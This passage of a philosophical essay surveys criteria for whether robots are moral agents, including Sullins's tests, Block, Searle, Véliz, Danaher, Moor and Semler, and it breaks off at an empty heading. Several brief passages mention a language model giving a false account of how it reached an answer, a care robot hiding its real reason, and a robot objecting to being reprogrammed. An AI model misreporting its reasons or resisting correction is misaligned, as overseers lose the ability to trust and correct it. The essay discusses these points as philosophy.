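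Stuart and Kneer also found, unexpectedly, that people tended to blame the robot *less* when its fertiliser made people ill than when nobody came to harm. The evidence is fairly weak. The difference only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance when Jarvis knew of the danger, and fell short when Jarvis did not. Stuart and Kneer suggested that when people have been hurt, participants look for a human who can take responsibility, and so are reluctant to leave the blame with a robot.

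If that is right, it should partly reassure Arkin, who worried that treating robots as responsible would complicate matters. But Stuart and Kneer cite earlier research in which the more people blamed an AI system, the less they blamed its owners, users and designers. Blaming a robot need not reduce anyone else's share of the blame, but people may behave as if it did. By contrast, *How Humans Judge Machines*, a book based on experiments with 5,904 people, reports that delegating work to artificial intelligence tends to move responsibility up the chain of command. If so, a hospital's managers could not count on being blamed less because they used a robot nurse, though junior staff might be.

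### Mental words, real minds and blame

People can describe a robot in mental terms, believe it has a mind, or hold it accountable, and can do any of these without the others. Jaime Banks gave people standard psychological tests of how they understand other minds. When a robot and a human behaved alike and gave the same social cues, participants attributed mental states to them equally. But when Banks asked directly whether the robot had a mind, about 60 per cent said no.

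Datteri (2025), in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots*, points out that few studies of human-robot interaction set out to test whether people believe a robot's mental states are real. Someone who says that a robot wants to hurt her may mean this literally. She may instead be using "wants" as shorthand for something non-mental, such as a state of the robot's program, or speaking as we do about characters in a story. Or she may assume the desire only because it helps her predict what the robot will do. People who mean any of these four things could give the same answer to a questionnaire, and Datteri criticises researchers for relying too directly on such answers to infer what people attribute to robots.

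Datteri also doubts that anyone can attribute a mental state to a robot without taking some view about whether the state is real. That would be a problem for the usual reading of these experiments, which is that people attribute mental states without deciding whether they are real. It is less of a problem for Sullins, because apparent intentions are enough for a robot to meet his criterion. An observer who thought the robot's malice was only a useful assumption could still find that assumption indispensable.

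Judgements of wrongness can also differ from judgements of blame. In a study by Shank and DeSanti, people read about an AI beauty contest judge that chose almost only lighter-skinned women as winners. They were comfortable calling this wrong and racist, but fewer than half said that a moral violation had occurred. Participants in the fertiliser experiment thought that the robot had acted as wrongly as the human, but blamed it less. One possible explanation is that people think of robots as Semler thinks of children, who can do wrong without being fully accountable. Another is that they call a harmful outcome "wrong" without thinking much about who caused it.

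According to Stuart and Kneer, people may correctly notice that a machine pursues goals, mistakenly infer that it has beliefs and desires, and then blame it because of these. In his tests, Sullins similarly moves from apparent intentions to moral agency, but he thought the last step was justified even if the beliefs and desires were only apparent. Experiments can show that people take this step, but they can't show whether it is justified.

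### Inclined or forced?

People could probably apply Sullins's tests without special training, because they already distinguish a robot that knew of a danger from one that did not, and they treat Robovie differently from a vending machine. A stricter criterion that required inspecting a robot's consciousness would be much harder to use.

People need little prompting to see intention in robots or to blame them. When three photographs show a robot turning its head, some people prefer to explain the movement by what the robot wants. After another robot chats about bonsai trees for a few minutes, most people hold it accountable for a decision made by somebody in another room. In *Holding Robots Responsible*, Bigman, Waytz and colleagues expect people to see robots as more responsible as the robots become more autonomous. If Sullins's tests measured only what people say, many machines could pass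 them long before anyone built the robot nurse he describes.

Sullins can reply that his tests depend on what observers are *forced* to assume, whereas the experiments measured what people were inclined to say. People who know some astronomy still say that the sun rises, but they are not forced to explain the dawn by the sun's movement. Marchesi and colleagues also describe an experiment in which people used similar mental terms to explain a robot's behaviour and a person's, such as burning a cake, but were less confident about the robot. If they had had no other way to understand the robot, they would probably have been as confident about it as about the person.

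To test whether people are forced to explain a robot's behaviour by its intentions, researchers would need to offer them a serious alternative. One group could watch a care robot for a week and explain its behaviour by its intentions, while another received the best available mechanical account and enough time to learn it. Both groups would then predict what the robot would do in new situations, such as when a patient hid her pills or asked it to keep a secret. If the first group kept predicting better, this would be good evidence that the robot's apparent intentions really helped explain its behaviour. If the robot merely put small objects away in the dark, the first group would soon lose any advantage.

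Shank and DeSanti found that people perceived more of a mind in harmful AI systems, and blamed them more, when they received information about the systems' algorithms. Perhaps the technical detail made the systems sound clever. So a daughter who thinks her father's robot is a devoted nurse might still think so after an engineer showed her its table of instructions, even if he could use it to predict everything the robot did.

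## Do the tests confuse seeming to be a moral agent with being one?

A daughter who goes on calling her father's robot devoted, after an engineer has shown her the table that runs it, is describing how it seems. Many critics of robot moral agency would say that the intention and responsibility tests can establish nothing more. Their charge runs like this:

1. A robot can pass the intention and responsibility tests even if its intentions and beliefs are merely apparent.
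2. A moral agent must have real intentions and beliefs.
3. Something can appear to have intentions and beliefs, even to careful observers, without having any.
4. So a robot could pass all three tests without being a moral agent.

Sullins stated the first premise himself, so he must either reject one of the other premises or explain why the conclusion is harmless. The dispute does not involve the autonomy test, because whether somebody is steering a robot does not depend on appearances.

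### What would a pass mean?

Being a moral agent might just mean passing the tests, as being league champion in football just means having the most points at the end of the season. It makes no sense to ask whether the team with the most points only appears to be the champion. If Sullins meant his tests this way, he has to reject the second premise, as Floridi and Sanders did when they stopped requiring mental states. He would also need to explain why the result should be called moral agency, since most people see a difference between a nurse who means well and a machine that only behaves as if it did.

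Passing the tests could instead be evidence of moral agency, as a fever is evidence of an infection. Sullins could then accept the whole argument and still use the tests, just as doctors take temperatures even though heatstroke can also cause a fever. To undermine the tests, a critic would have to show that robots without real intentions are likely to pass, not just that one could.

The tests could instead serve as a rule for deciding which machines to treat as moral agents. Many countries let people vote at eighteen, although nobody believes that sound judgement begins exactly at that age. Such a rule is good if people can apply it easily and the results are mostly good. The objection that the tests confuse seeming with being then matters only if treating something as a moral agent when it isn't one would do harm, for example if we blamed a robot and overlooked the manager who bought it.

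Sullins wrote sentences that fit each of these readings. He said that a robot that passes all three tests "is a moral agent", with no hint that it might turn out not to be. He also said that its beliefs may be merely apparent, which would be strange if passing were only evidence of real beliefs. In that case, we should withdraw the verdict on learning that the beliefs were not real, just as a doctor stops suspecting an infection on learning that her patient held the thermometer against a radiator. Sullins thought that we need not withdraw it.

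Elsewhere he seems to have treated the tests as evidence of moral agency. He said he need not prove that a robot has intentionality "in the strongest sense" because nobody can prove it of humans either, and proof matters only if there is some fact beyond passing the tests to prove. He urged us to grant robots the status of moral equals "the moment it is deserved", so a robot could presumably deserve it before anyone noticed. He also wrote that his robot nurse understands its role in the health care system, not that it *seems* to. But he used language that suits a rule as well, about what we can "ascribe" to a robot and must "grant" it.

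On balance, Sullins's paper suggests that being a moral agent consists in passing the tests, at least at the level where nurses, patients and robots interact. But his main defence, the remark about proof, supports only the view that passing is evidence of moral agency. The fact that nobody can prove a silent patient is in pain does not mean that pain is only wincing.

### Passing from a stored table

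Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it. He began with the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. Block thought human judges were unreliable because they might reject an intelligent machine for its machine-like style, and because they are easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum's program imitating a psychiatrist took about two hundred lines of code and worked mainly by picking out key words. For example, someone who mentioned her father would get a stock question about fathers. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to the program in private.

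Block therefore considered a view that doesn't rely on judges, that a thing is intelligent if it can respond sensibly to whatever anyone might say to it. He then described a machine that meets this condition. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour. Whatever a visitor types, the machine finds a stored conversation that began the same way and prints the next line. Its answers are as good as the programmers' own, but Block thought it was no more intelligent than a toaster.

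Nobody could build this machine. If a visitor could say any of a thousand things at each of thirty turns, the programmers would have to prepare for 10<sup>90</sup> conversations, and the observable universe contains only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. But Block's argument requires only that the machine be possible in principle, because one example of sensible behaviour without intelligence is enough to show that intelligence does not consist in behaving sensibly.

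A robot nurse could work the same way, with a stored response to every possible situation on a ward. It would stop for a patient who had fallen, leave alone a man doing his exercises, and make amends that suited each person it had let down. People on the ward could predict it best by assuming that it cared for its patients, so it would pass even a strengthened version of Sullins's tests. Yet it would only look up responses, without ever considering what anyone needed. If such a robot is possible, passing the tests cannot be what makes something a moral agent. The example does little to weaken the view that passing is evidence of moral agency, since no robot we ever meet will work by looking up a stored response to every situation.

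In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), Hanoch Ben-Yami agreed that Block's machine lacks intelligence but attributed this to its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. He compared it to a man who woos a woman by reciting poetry that somebody else is whispering to him. The comparison could also apply to the robot nurse. Its programmers made every decision in advance, so it resembles a telerobot with a very long delay. The autonomy test does not exclude it, because nobody is controlling it now. Sullins could revise the test to require that a robot work out for itself what to do, but he would then need to know how a robot produced its behaviour before he could say whether it had passed. This is close to what Block set out to prove about intelligence.

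Ordinary pretence is a fairly minor problem for Sullins. Block noticed that someone can pretend perfectly to be in pain, but it is hard to see how anything unintelligent could pretend perfectly to be intelligent. Moral agency is like intelligence in this way. Suppose a man nurses a rich widow with apparent devotion because he hopes to inherit her house. He doesn't care about her, but he has intentions, and he could not act the part without knowing what a nurse owes a patient. He is a moral agent who is behaving badly, and a robot that was really putting on an act would probably be a moral agent too. The machine with the stored table is a bigger problem because it has no purpose at all, honest or dishonest.

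### Symbols, intentions and zombies

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), John Searle reached a conclusion similar to Block's. He imagined himself locked in a room with a rulebook, written in English, for matching Chinese characters to other Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions, and he passes out answers so good that they take him for a native speaker, although he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. A computer running a program does no more than he does, so Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. He thought putting the computer inside a robot wouldn't help. Some of the characters might come from a camera and others might move the robot's arms, but the man in the room would not know this and would understand no more than before.

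Searle meant intentionality in the sense of aboutness, but his argument also bears on intentions, because a robot cannot intend to hurt Edith unless something in it is about Edith. If he is right, a robot nurse that apologises for leaving her on the floor has only matched one string of symbols to another. Many philosophers reply that the man is only part of the system, and that the whole room might understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, making him the whole system, and still understand no Chinese. This answer is less convincing than it sounds, because nobody knows what would go on in the head of a person who had memorised enough rules to hold any conversation in Chinese.

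Johnson, in *Computer systems* (2006), which appeared in the same year as Sullins's article, drew on the philosophy of action instead. She listed five conditions that behaviour must meet before we can judge it morally as an action:

1. The agent has an internal state made up of beliefs, desires and other mental states, one of which is an "intending to act".
2. The agent does something outwardly, by moving its body in some way.
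3. The internal state causes the outward behaviour.
4. The behaviour has an effect in the world.
5. The effect is on a moral patient, whom it can help or harm.

Johnson thought that computers meet every condition except the first. When a computer switches off a life-support machine, a change inside it causes an outward event, and the event kills someone, but the computer has no intending to act. To explain what an intending to act adds to beliefs and desires, Johnson imagined two men, John and Jack, who have the same beliefs and desires about a woman called Mary. Each has a gun within reach, but only John shoots her. For Johnson, the difference is that John freely formed an intending to act.

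One can see why she wanted such a condition. Block remarks that the same movements might be throwing if they had one mental cause and a dance to shake off ants if they had another. Similarly, whether a robot's arm hits a patient or merely swings into her depends on what, if anything, the robot was trying to do.

Johnson traced the intentions behind a machine's behaviour to people. A landmine may kill a child years after a battle. Neither its designer nor the soldier who laid it meant to kill that child, but their intentions explain why it was there and why it exploded. She took the same view of a program that learns to break into computers in ways its designer cannot follow. The designer and the user are taking a risk with something they do not fully understand.

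Johnson's argument proves less than she claimed. Some computers behave in ways that no fixed rule determines, which might resemble human freedom. Johnson replied that we have "no way of knowing" whether the resemblance is close enough, since people and computers have different bodies and human freedom is itself somewhat mysterious. That is a reason to suspend judgement, but she concluded that computers can never be moral agents by themselves. She had a better case for rejecting talk of computers "as if" they had mental states. Stretching the word "mental" to cover what happens in a computer changes the word's meaning without teaching us anything about the computer. Sullins risks a similar mistake when he counts a program as a belief.

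Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, compared algorithms to the zombies of philosophy, imaginary beings that are physically like us and behave as we do but have no experiences. A moral zombie would give to charity and betray people without feeling empathy or guilt. Véliz argued that it could do good and harm, as a hurricane can, but could not act for moral reasons. If a robot sees a woman struggling with her groceries and offers to carry them, her struggle is, according to Véliz, an instruction to the robot and not a reason, because the robot has no desires and no idea what aching arms feel like. She added that people can program an algorithm but cannot persuade it by giving it good reasons.

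This last claim was easier to accept in 2021. Anyone can now give a chatbot a reason in plain English to change its answer, and it often will. Véliz could reply that the words are just another input, and that people can also persuade a chatbot with bad reasons. That is a good reply, but it changes the question from whether a machine can respond to reasons at all to how well it distinguishes good reasons from bad ones. We can learn a lot about that from how the machine behaves.

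Véliz blamed these failings on a lack of sentience, because she thought that nobody could understand what it means to inflict pain without having felt any. People born unable to feel physical pain are a difficulty for her view, since they can know that it is wrong to burn someone, though they have other kinds of suffering to draw on. Kenneth Himma, in *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency* (2009), considered whether the conditions for accountability require consciousness. As Behdadi and Munthe quote him, a moral agent must be able to make free choices, deliberate about what it ought to do, and understand and apply moral rules correctly in paradigm cases. Himma thought that deliberation and understanding require consciousness, which Semler would deny, but he also thought that a sufficiently sophisticated machine could be conscious. Requiring consciousness therefore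 does not by itself exclude robots, but it makes their moral agency much harder to establish, because behaviour is a poor guide to whether anything is conscious.

### Is it any easier to prove of people?

Sullins could reply to all these critics that they want something nobody can supply even for humans. A patient infers her nurse's intentions from what he says and does because she cannot inspect them directly, and it may seem unfair to demand more of a robot.

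However, the patient has evidence beyond behaviour. She knows from her own case that someone with a human brain and upbringing can mean well. Her nurse has both, so she can reasonably suppose that his kindness has the same sort of cause as hers. She can't draw the same inference about the robot, which has neither. Véliz similarly put the burden of proof on anyone who claims that algorithms are sentient, and suggested that a machine would probably need a body like ours to be sentient, because racing hearts and sweating skin are part of how we feel.

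Thought experiments about aliens seem to count against this. Block imagined that we trade with Martians, enjoy their films and write for their journals, and then discover that their minds work on quite different principles. He thought it would be crude chauvinism to conclude that they were not intelligent. Danaher, in *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle* (2020), imagined someone learning from doctors that her spouse of twenty years is a silicon-based alien from Andromeda. He thought it would take remarkable cruelty to deny the spouse's moral status because of this.

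These examples show that a being can have a mind without having our constitution, but not that constitution is irrelevant to the evidence. We would trust the Martians' behaviour as evidence of a mind partly because nobody had designed them to resemble us. If a film studio had built them to play intelligent Martians, their conversation would have another explanation, and we would want to know much more before deciding whether they had minds. Robots are more like the studio's Martians because people built them to behave as if they cared, which matters more than their being made of metal.

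The philosopher Michael Hauskeller raises a similar objection, and Danaher replies that genetically designed children would have the same moral status as any others. That is true, but parents who chose genes to make their daughter kind would succeed only if she were kind, whereas a company that wants its robot to sound kind may succeed without making it kind.

Searle had a more basic objection to arguments from other minds. He said the problem was what we attribute to other people when we say they understand things, not how we know that they do. When a patient says that her nurse means well, she is attributing more to him than a pattern of behaviour, however she came to know it. So even if she can't prove his intentions are real, it does not follow that apparent ones would be just as good.

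According to Behdadi and Munthe, Johansson makes a more cautious argument. Johansson accepts that moral agents need desires and beliefs, and maybe consciousness, but recommends treating anything that shows the usual signs of these as if it had them. Sullins could adopt this argument and drop his claim that merely apparent beliefs are enough. He would keep the ordinary meaning of "moral agent" and, in practice, still classify the same robots as moral agents.

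### Does morality already run on appearances?

Mark Coeckelbergh made a bolder case for relying on appearances in *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility* (2009) and *Moral appearances* (2010). He argued that people respond to how others appear and do not check for the mental states that philosophers require. If robots appeared to us in the right way, we could therefore ascribe a "virtual" kind of agency and responsibility to them. He thought apparent emotions were important because a robot that only followed rules would be like a psychopath. According to Behdadi and Munthe, he also suggested machines could have artificial versions of remorse, guilt and pride, which would help them learn to behave better.

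Coeckelbergh is right that we seldom check whether people are as they appear, but we do check when enough depends on it. If a charming nurse is found to have emptied a patient's bank account, the family will say that she only seemed kind. Courts can spend days deciding whether a defendant meant to do what he did. Coeckelbergh could answer that bank records and testimony are appearances too, but the family and the court use them as evidence of something else, the intentions of the nurse and the defendant.

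Danaher's theory, which he calls ethical behaviourism, rests on the point that we can correct appearances only with more appearances. Suppose a friend limps into your office complaining of a sore leg, and the next day you see him running up and down the street. You have good reason to think he was faking, but only because you watched how he behaved. Danaher allows that something hidden, such as sentience, may be what ultimately gives a being its moral status, but he holds that consistent behaviour is enough to justify believing it is present. He concludes that if a robot consistently behaves roughly like a being whose moral status we accept, we should give the robot the same status or reconsider our reasons for giving it to the other being. He would apply this even to a philosophical zombie, because nobody could confirm that it was one.

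A humanlike face is not enough to meet this standard. In October 2017 Saudi Arabia granted citizenship to Sophia, a robot that could smirk and raise its eyebrows but had limited conversation. Sarah Porter, the founder of a technology conference, joked that she was putting her smartphone in a dress and calling it Isobel. Danaher can accept the criticism behind the joke, since his theory requires a robot's behaviour to hold up under much closer examination than Sophia's would have.

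Ethical behaviourism is mainly a theory of what we owe to robots, and so of moral patients, although Danaher words its central principle to cover both "rights and duties". It is harder to apply to moral agents. A yelp and a flinch may suggest that an animal is in pain, but to look like a moral agent under close examination, a robot would have to act well or badly for intelligible reasons, over a long time, in situations that nobody had prepared it for.

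Mistakes about moral agency also have different consequences from mistakes about moral status. Danaher notes that philosophers who are unsure whether something has moral status usually prefer to err by including it, because mistreating a being that matters is worse than being needlessly considerate to one that doesn't. But if we wrongly treat a robot as a moral agent, other people may suffer for it. Suppose a robot gives a patient a fatal injection, and the hospital wipes the robot's memory, announces that it has dealt with the culprit and closes the file. The people who could have prevented the death learn nothing from it, and the next robot may kill another patient in the same way.

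If we wrongly deny that a robot is a moral agent, however, we may blame its makers for a choice that was its own. Danaher quotes the disability rights writers Arstein-Kerslake and Flynn, who think it more dangerous to deny moral agency to people with disabilities than to accept that everyone has it. But they were defending people whom others might prevent from making their own decisions, and a robot without desires would lose nothing if we made its decisions for it.

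Behdadi and Munthe nevertheless recommend erring on the side of inclusion for moral agents too. It would be safer to be considerate to a robot whose status was in doubt but still hold people to account for everything it did. Sullins would find this difficult for a robot that had passed his tests, because he thought such a robot would have both rights and responsibilities.

### Could we drop the question?

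Behdadi and Munthe would prefer to ask how far, and in what ways, machines should take part in human practices that normally presuppose moral agency, such as holding one another responsible, rather than what makes something a moral agent. A hospital might let a robot apologise to a patient for being late but not let it take the blame for a missing dose of morphine. The staff could agree on this without settling what an intention is. Behdadi and Munthe suggest that we could approach very advanced machines that learn as we do children, whom we treat as more responsible as they grow up.

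They admit that their proposal faces a "demarcation problem". A criterion that excludes every machine from a practice may also exclude some people who belong in it, and one that includes all those people may also let in machines that don't belong. For example, if the hospital required everyone who apologised to feel remorse, some of its surgeons would not be allowed to apologise.

Véliz found the proposal unsatisfying. She thought we ask whether machines are moral agents because we care about the practical implications, not out of metaphysical curiosity. If they are not, someone else must take responsibility for what they do, and if they are, we should presumably sue them when they break the law and consider giving them rights. Behdadi and Munthe could reply that they ask directly who should take responsibility. But to answer that well, they need to know whether a robot can understand a criticism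 and will act differently afterwards because it sees the point. These are parts of the original question about moral agency, but they may be easier to answer.

Philosophy Now's *Will Robots Need Their Own Ethics* similarly argues that even if robots cannot be ethical agents in the strict sense, they could and should participate in a form of ethics it calls "paraethics". Sullins comes closest to these proposals if we read his tests as a rule for how to treat machines. But he offered a single rule for every purpose, and there is no obvious reason why a robot that may apologise should also take the blame.

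### Signs that machines learn from us

Passing the tests is strong evidence of moral agency only if things that are not moral agents would rarely pass. In 2006, it would have been very surprising for a robot to apologise without a script and give a fitting reason. Now a language model trained on people's confessions, letters of complaint and novels about guilt can produce a moving apology whether or not it understands what it did wrong.

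The strength of a good apology as evidence that a robot is a moral agent depends on how often a mere mechanism would apologise just as well. Suppose, using invented figures, that the odds that a robot is a moral agent are 1 to 100 before it says anything, and that a moral agent would apologise well nine times in ten. If a mere mechanism would do so only one time in a hundred, a moral agent is 90 times as likely to apologise well (0.9 ÷ 0.01). A good apology then raises the odds to 90 to 100, a probability of about 47 per cent. But if a mechanism trained on human apologies would apologise well eight times in ten, the ratio is only about 1.1 (0.9 ÷ 0.8), and the same words would leave the probability at about 1 per cent.

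We can therefore learn much less than before about language models' moral understanding from what they say. This doesn't prove that they lack it, and learning to predict what people say about their duties might even be a way of acquiring some. A robot's conduct is still better evidence than its words, but developers train conduct too, and a company that sells care robots has a strong incentive to reward behaviour that customers will mistake for a conscience.

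Researchers can also look inside these systems. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced some of the steps by which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku arrived at its answers. When it wrote a rhyming couplet, it often internally represented a possible rhyming word before it began the second line. If the researchers suppressed that word, the model wrote a different line ending in a different rhyme. This is modest evidence that the model was working towards a goal, and the finished poem alone could not have provided it.

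Researchers also asked a language model how it had added 36 and 59. It replied that it had carried the one, as children learn to do at school. Inside the model, one pathway had estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. The model's explanation accurately described how people add but not what it had done. A care robot might likewise tell us that it skipped a patient's wash because she was asleep, when its real reason was that her room was furthest from the charger. If engineers could check the robot's internal workings, they could detect false explanations that they could never identify from conversation alone. They could also recognise a robot that worked from a stored table.

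Danaher would count such findings as behaviour, because he uses the word for everything observable, including brain activity. He points out that neuroscientists learn which brain activity goes with pleasure by asking people in scanners what they feel. This is harder with a robot, because its reports are among the things researchers want to check. They can avoid part of the problem by changing something inside the robot and observing the effect. Suppose they suppressed one pattern of activity, and the robot stopped making amends to patients it had let down but did the rest of its work as before. That pattern would have much of the function of a belief in a duty. Sullins could take this as better evidence than anything a patient could observe only if he gave up the idea that the patient's level of abstraction is enough.

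## Which other criteria have been proposed, and do they do better?

Sullins let the people around a robot judge from its behavior whether it is a moral agent. Other philosophers have looked at what a machine can say about right and wrong, how its designers represented ethics in it, or how much depends on the decisions people delegate to it.

### A Turing test for morality

In *Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent* (2000), Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed a "moral Turing test". It works like the ordinary Turing test, except that the judge asks only about morality. The machine passes if judges cannot identify it more often than they would by guessing. Nobody has to decide beforehand which moral theory is true, so the judges could include both people who think only consequences matter and people who believe in absolute duties.

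Allen and his colleagues doubted that conversation was enough, because it gives so much weight to being articulate. They considered instead showing the judge descriptions of what a person and a machine had done, but a machine might then fail by behaving too well. If one of two night nurses never lost patience with a man who rang his bell forty times, a judge might correctly guess that this nurse was the robot. In a comparative version, the judge therefore says which of the two behaved less morally, and the machine passes if judges do not choose it more often than the person. Allen and his colleagues also had doubts about this version because, as DeBaets (2014) explains in *Can a Robot Pursue the Good?*, people often act immorally, and we might not accept the same behaviour from our machines.

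In *Attributions Toward Artificial Agents in a Modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni and colleagues asked people to compare moral judgements written by GPT-4 with judgements written by humans. Participants rated GPT-4's judgements as better in almost every respect, so it in effect passed the comparative version of the test. It did badly on another version because participants could tell which judgements came from a computer, possibly from their higher quality.

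This does not show that GPT-4 is a moral agent. A bereavement leaflet may give better advice than most friends do, but nobody thinks the leaflet is an agent. *Moral Machines and the Threat of Ethical Nihilism* describes the moral Turing test as a way to judge the success of an automated moral agent, which is different from deciding whether a machine is a moral agent. Passing the test would not be good evidence that a machine can be trusted either, since a swindler also knows what an honest person would say.

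Unlike Sullins's tests, the moral Turing test has a definite procedure and a pass mark. But it only examines behaviour, and in its original form only conversation. A telerobot would pass easily if its operator answered the questions, while a kind man who was bad at explaining himself might fail. Philosophers still disagree about the test. Bohn defended it in *The Moral Turing Test* and again in 2025, and Diane Proudfoot compared it with Turing's own test in 2024.

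### Four kinds of ethical agent

In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, Moor restated a classification he had published in 2006. An ethical impact agent is anything whose actions do good or harm, including a digital watch that helps its owner get to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has ethical safeguards built into its design, like a cash machine that limits withdrawals. An explicit ethical agent can identify ethical information in a range of situations, work out what it should do, and reasonably resolve conflicts between principles. A full ethical agent can also do this, and has features such as consciousness, intentionality and free will. Moor's main example is a normal adult human.

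Whether a machine is an ethical impact agent depends only on its effects, while the other kinds of agency depend on what is inside it. Moor still wanted to judge an explicit agent's competence mainly by its behaviour. Researchers could compare its decisions with people's, but people disagree about ethics, so he thought asking the machine to justify its decisions was more credible. If its justifications were as persuasive as those of good human decision-makers, that would be evidence of its competence in that area. This standard was more demanding in 2009 than it is today, because language models can now write a persuasive justification for almost anything.

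The line between implicit and explicit ethical agents is hard to draw. In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan give a simple example of an explicit agent. When a self-driving car cannot avoid a crash, it counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the smaller number, because this will maximise total happiness and maximising total happiness is the right thing to do. But an insurance company might program a car to do the same to reduce its claims. If only the first car is an explicit ethical agent, the difference seems to lie in its designers' reasons. The Andersons' care robot EthEl raises the same difficulty, because the moral words in its table do not affect what it does. Formosa and Ryan accept that there may be marginal cases.

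Moor also separated whether a robot is competent to make a decision from whether we should let it. A robot might be able to choose a patient's dinner, but the patient may still prefer to choose it. This distinction is useful because a robot could pass all of Sullins's tests and still be the wrong one to make a particular decision.

Moor and Sullins disagree most about what we would owe a robot nurse that was not conscious. Moor thought that robots short of full ethical agency would have no rights, so engineers could repair or reprogram them. Sullins held that a robot that met his requirements would have rights whether or not it was a person. If such a robot objected to being reprogrammed, Sullins would take the objection seriously, while Moor could treat it as a fault to repair.

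### From amoral machines to moral agents

Asaro's continuum runs from amoral robots, which merely extend their users, as guns and cars do, to fully autonomous moral agents. He pointed out that society already recognises stages in between. Children, for example, cannot sign contracts or buy alcohol, and we do not hold them fully responsible for what they do.

Asaro placed robots with "moral significance" just above amoral robots. Their decisions matter morally, however they make them. Robots with moral intelligence, such as EthEl, come next. Robots with "dynamic moral intelligence" can also learn new ethical lessons or even develop their own ethical system. He suggested that full moral agency might require consciousness, self-awareness, the ability to feel pain or fear death, and the ability to evaluate one's own ethical system.

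These stages don't form a single scale. Moral significance depends on which decisions people entrust to something. Asaro noted that people could also make such decisions by rolling dice, so if a hospital used dice to allocate its last bed, the dice would have as much moral significance as a robot doing the same job. Moral intelligence depends on what a robot's designers built into it, and full agency depends mostly on inner capacities. A robot that felt pain but had no ethical system would have no obvious place on the continuum.

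Asaro was more interested in preventing robots from doing harm than in settling what they are. He recommended starting from legal responsibility, because courts can make a corporation pay for a dangerous product without first deciding what moral agency is. His continuum suits this purpose, since we could trust robots with more as they improved, much as we do with children. But he only listed what full agency might require, so we could not use the continuum to tell when a robot had reached it.

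### A body, empathy and an aim

DeBaets set four requirements. A moral agent must have a body, in the sense that its decisions lead to physical actions, though it may decide in one place and act in another. It must learn, which means changing how it makes decisions as well as storing information. It needs at least enough empathy to recognise that others have thoughts and needs of their own. For example, a robot that answers cries for help must be able to tell a toddler from a magazine rack. Finally, it must be oriented towards the good, which means that its designers must build it to be moral and it must also want to be moral.

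DeBaets's criteria are largely behavioural, like Sullins's, even though empathy and desire sound like inner capacities. She did not require consciousness, and she thought that an agent's decisions and actions matter at least as much as the processing behind them. Requiring empathy improves on Sullins's responsibility test, because a nurse cannot do much for her patients without some idea of what they want.

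The other requirements are less convincing. DeBaets required moral agents to have a body so that they could have a real impact on the world, but a program that wrongly stops a widow's pension has a real impact without one. Her requirement that moral agents be oriented towards the good also seems to exclude villains, whereas a malicious robot could pass the intention test. DeBaets allowed that a moral agent can act immorally, so she may have meant only that it must have some notion of the good, even if it can fail to live up to it.

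She also thought that an advanced robot could improve its moral decisions by reprogramming its own rules, but that it would have to keep some of its original goals or risk becoming a dangerous "rogue". This is sensible engineering, but designers would be deliberately giving the robot goals it could not give up. Hakli and Mäkelä argued that such goals undermine a robot's responsibility for its actions. DeBaets could reply that all freedom has limits, and that people are also limited by their circumstances and past actions.

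### Practical wisdom

In his later work, Sullins turned to what he called artificial phronesis. "Phronesis" is Aristotle's word for practical wisdom, the ability to see what a particular situation calls for when no rule settles it. Sullins asked whether engineers could build a functional equivalent into a machine. He thought a machine would need one to be a moral agent on a level with humans, but he didn't claim that engineers could build it.

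Suppose Edith, EthEl's patient, refuses her tablet on the anniversary of her husband's death. A wise nurse might sit with her for a while and try again after lunch. The three tests of 2006 do little to assess this kind of judgement. A robot could pass them by showing obvious purpose and devotion to its patients, yet still be tactless and foolish.

Artificial phronesis seems to add to the three criteria rather than replace them. Sullins still wanted a capacity that works like the human one, whatever it is made of, which fits his earlier refusal to require consciousness. But phronesis, or practical wisdom, would be a poor minimum standard for moral agency, because foolish people can do wrong too. It makes more sense as a standard for judging whether a robot, like the one he had described, is fit to work as a nurse.

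### Moral agency without feeling

Semler calls accounts like Sullins's "highly revisionary" because they count more things as moral agents than the usual criteria do. Semler's own criteria are the four capacities of a responsible agent: intentional action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons and moral understanding. All four are internal, and Semler argues separately that each is possible without consciousness.

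The beliefs, desires and intentions behind an action need not feel like anything. For example, there is nothing it is like to believe that Switzerland is a country. The concept of pain is a harder case, because knowing what pain is seems to include knowing how it feels. Semler answers that we also have a concept of other people's pain. An agent with only this concept would know that people want to avoid pain and that causing it is bad, which is enough to know what it ought to do.

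To respond to moral reasons, an agent must notice what matters morally, treat it as a reason for or against acting, and be able to change its decision when the reasons change. It could learn from another person that someone was hurt, without feeling anything itself. For moral understanding, Semler borrows a list of abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills, including explaining in one's own words why an act is wrong and reaching the right conclusion about a similar case.

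Semler then imagines a zombie that has harmed someone. It can explain why it acted and why this was wrong, and it offers its victim compensation. Semler does not see why its lack of feeling should stop us from holding it responsible. Véliz would say that it does not really understand what it did, because it has never felt anything. Semler replies that people often understand wrongs they have never suffered, as when a man understands the significance of what a woman faces at work. But the man has presumably been humiliated at some time, so his understanding may still depend on feeling. Semler admits that such examples involve conscious people, but claims at least to have shifted the burden of proof to those who think consciousness is necessary.

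These criteria fit the ordinary idea of a moral agent better than Sullins's do. They exclude a robot that merely looks up stored responses, because it has no beliefs or desires. But they are harder to apply, because we would usually test the abilities on Hills's list by talking to someone, and a language model can seem to have all of them. In *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler denies that existing AI systems have any mental states. If so, they cannot even act intentionally, however well they explain why stealing is wrong.

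Semler also suggests that, if only conscious beings can be moral patients, a moral agent without consciousness could have duties to us even though we had none to it. Sullins, who thought that rights and responsibilities go together, would reject this.

### Ten criteria for language models

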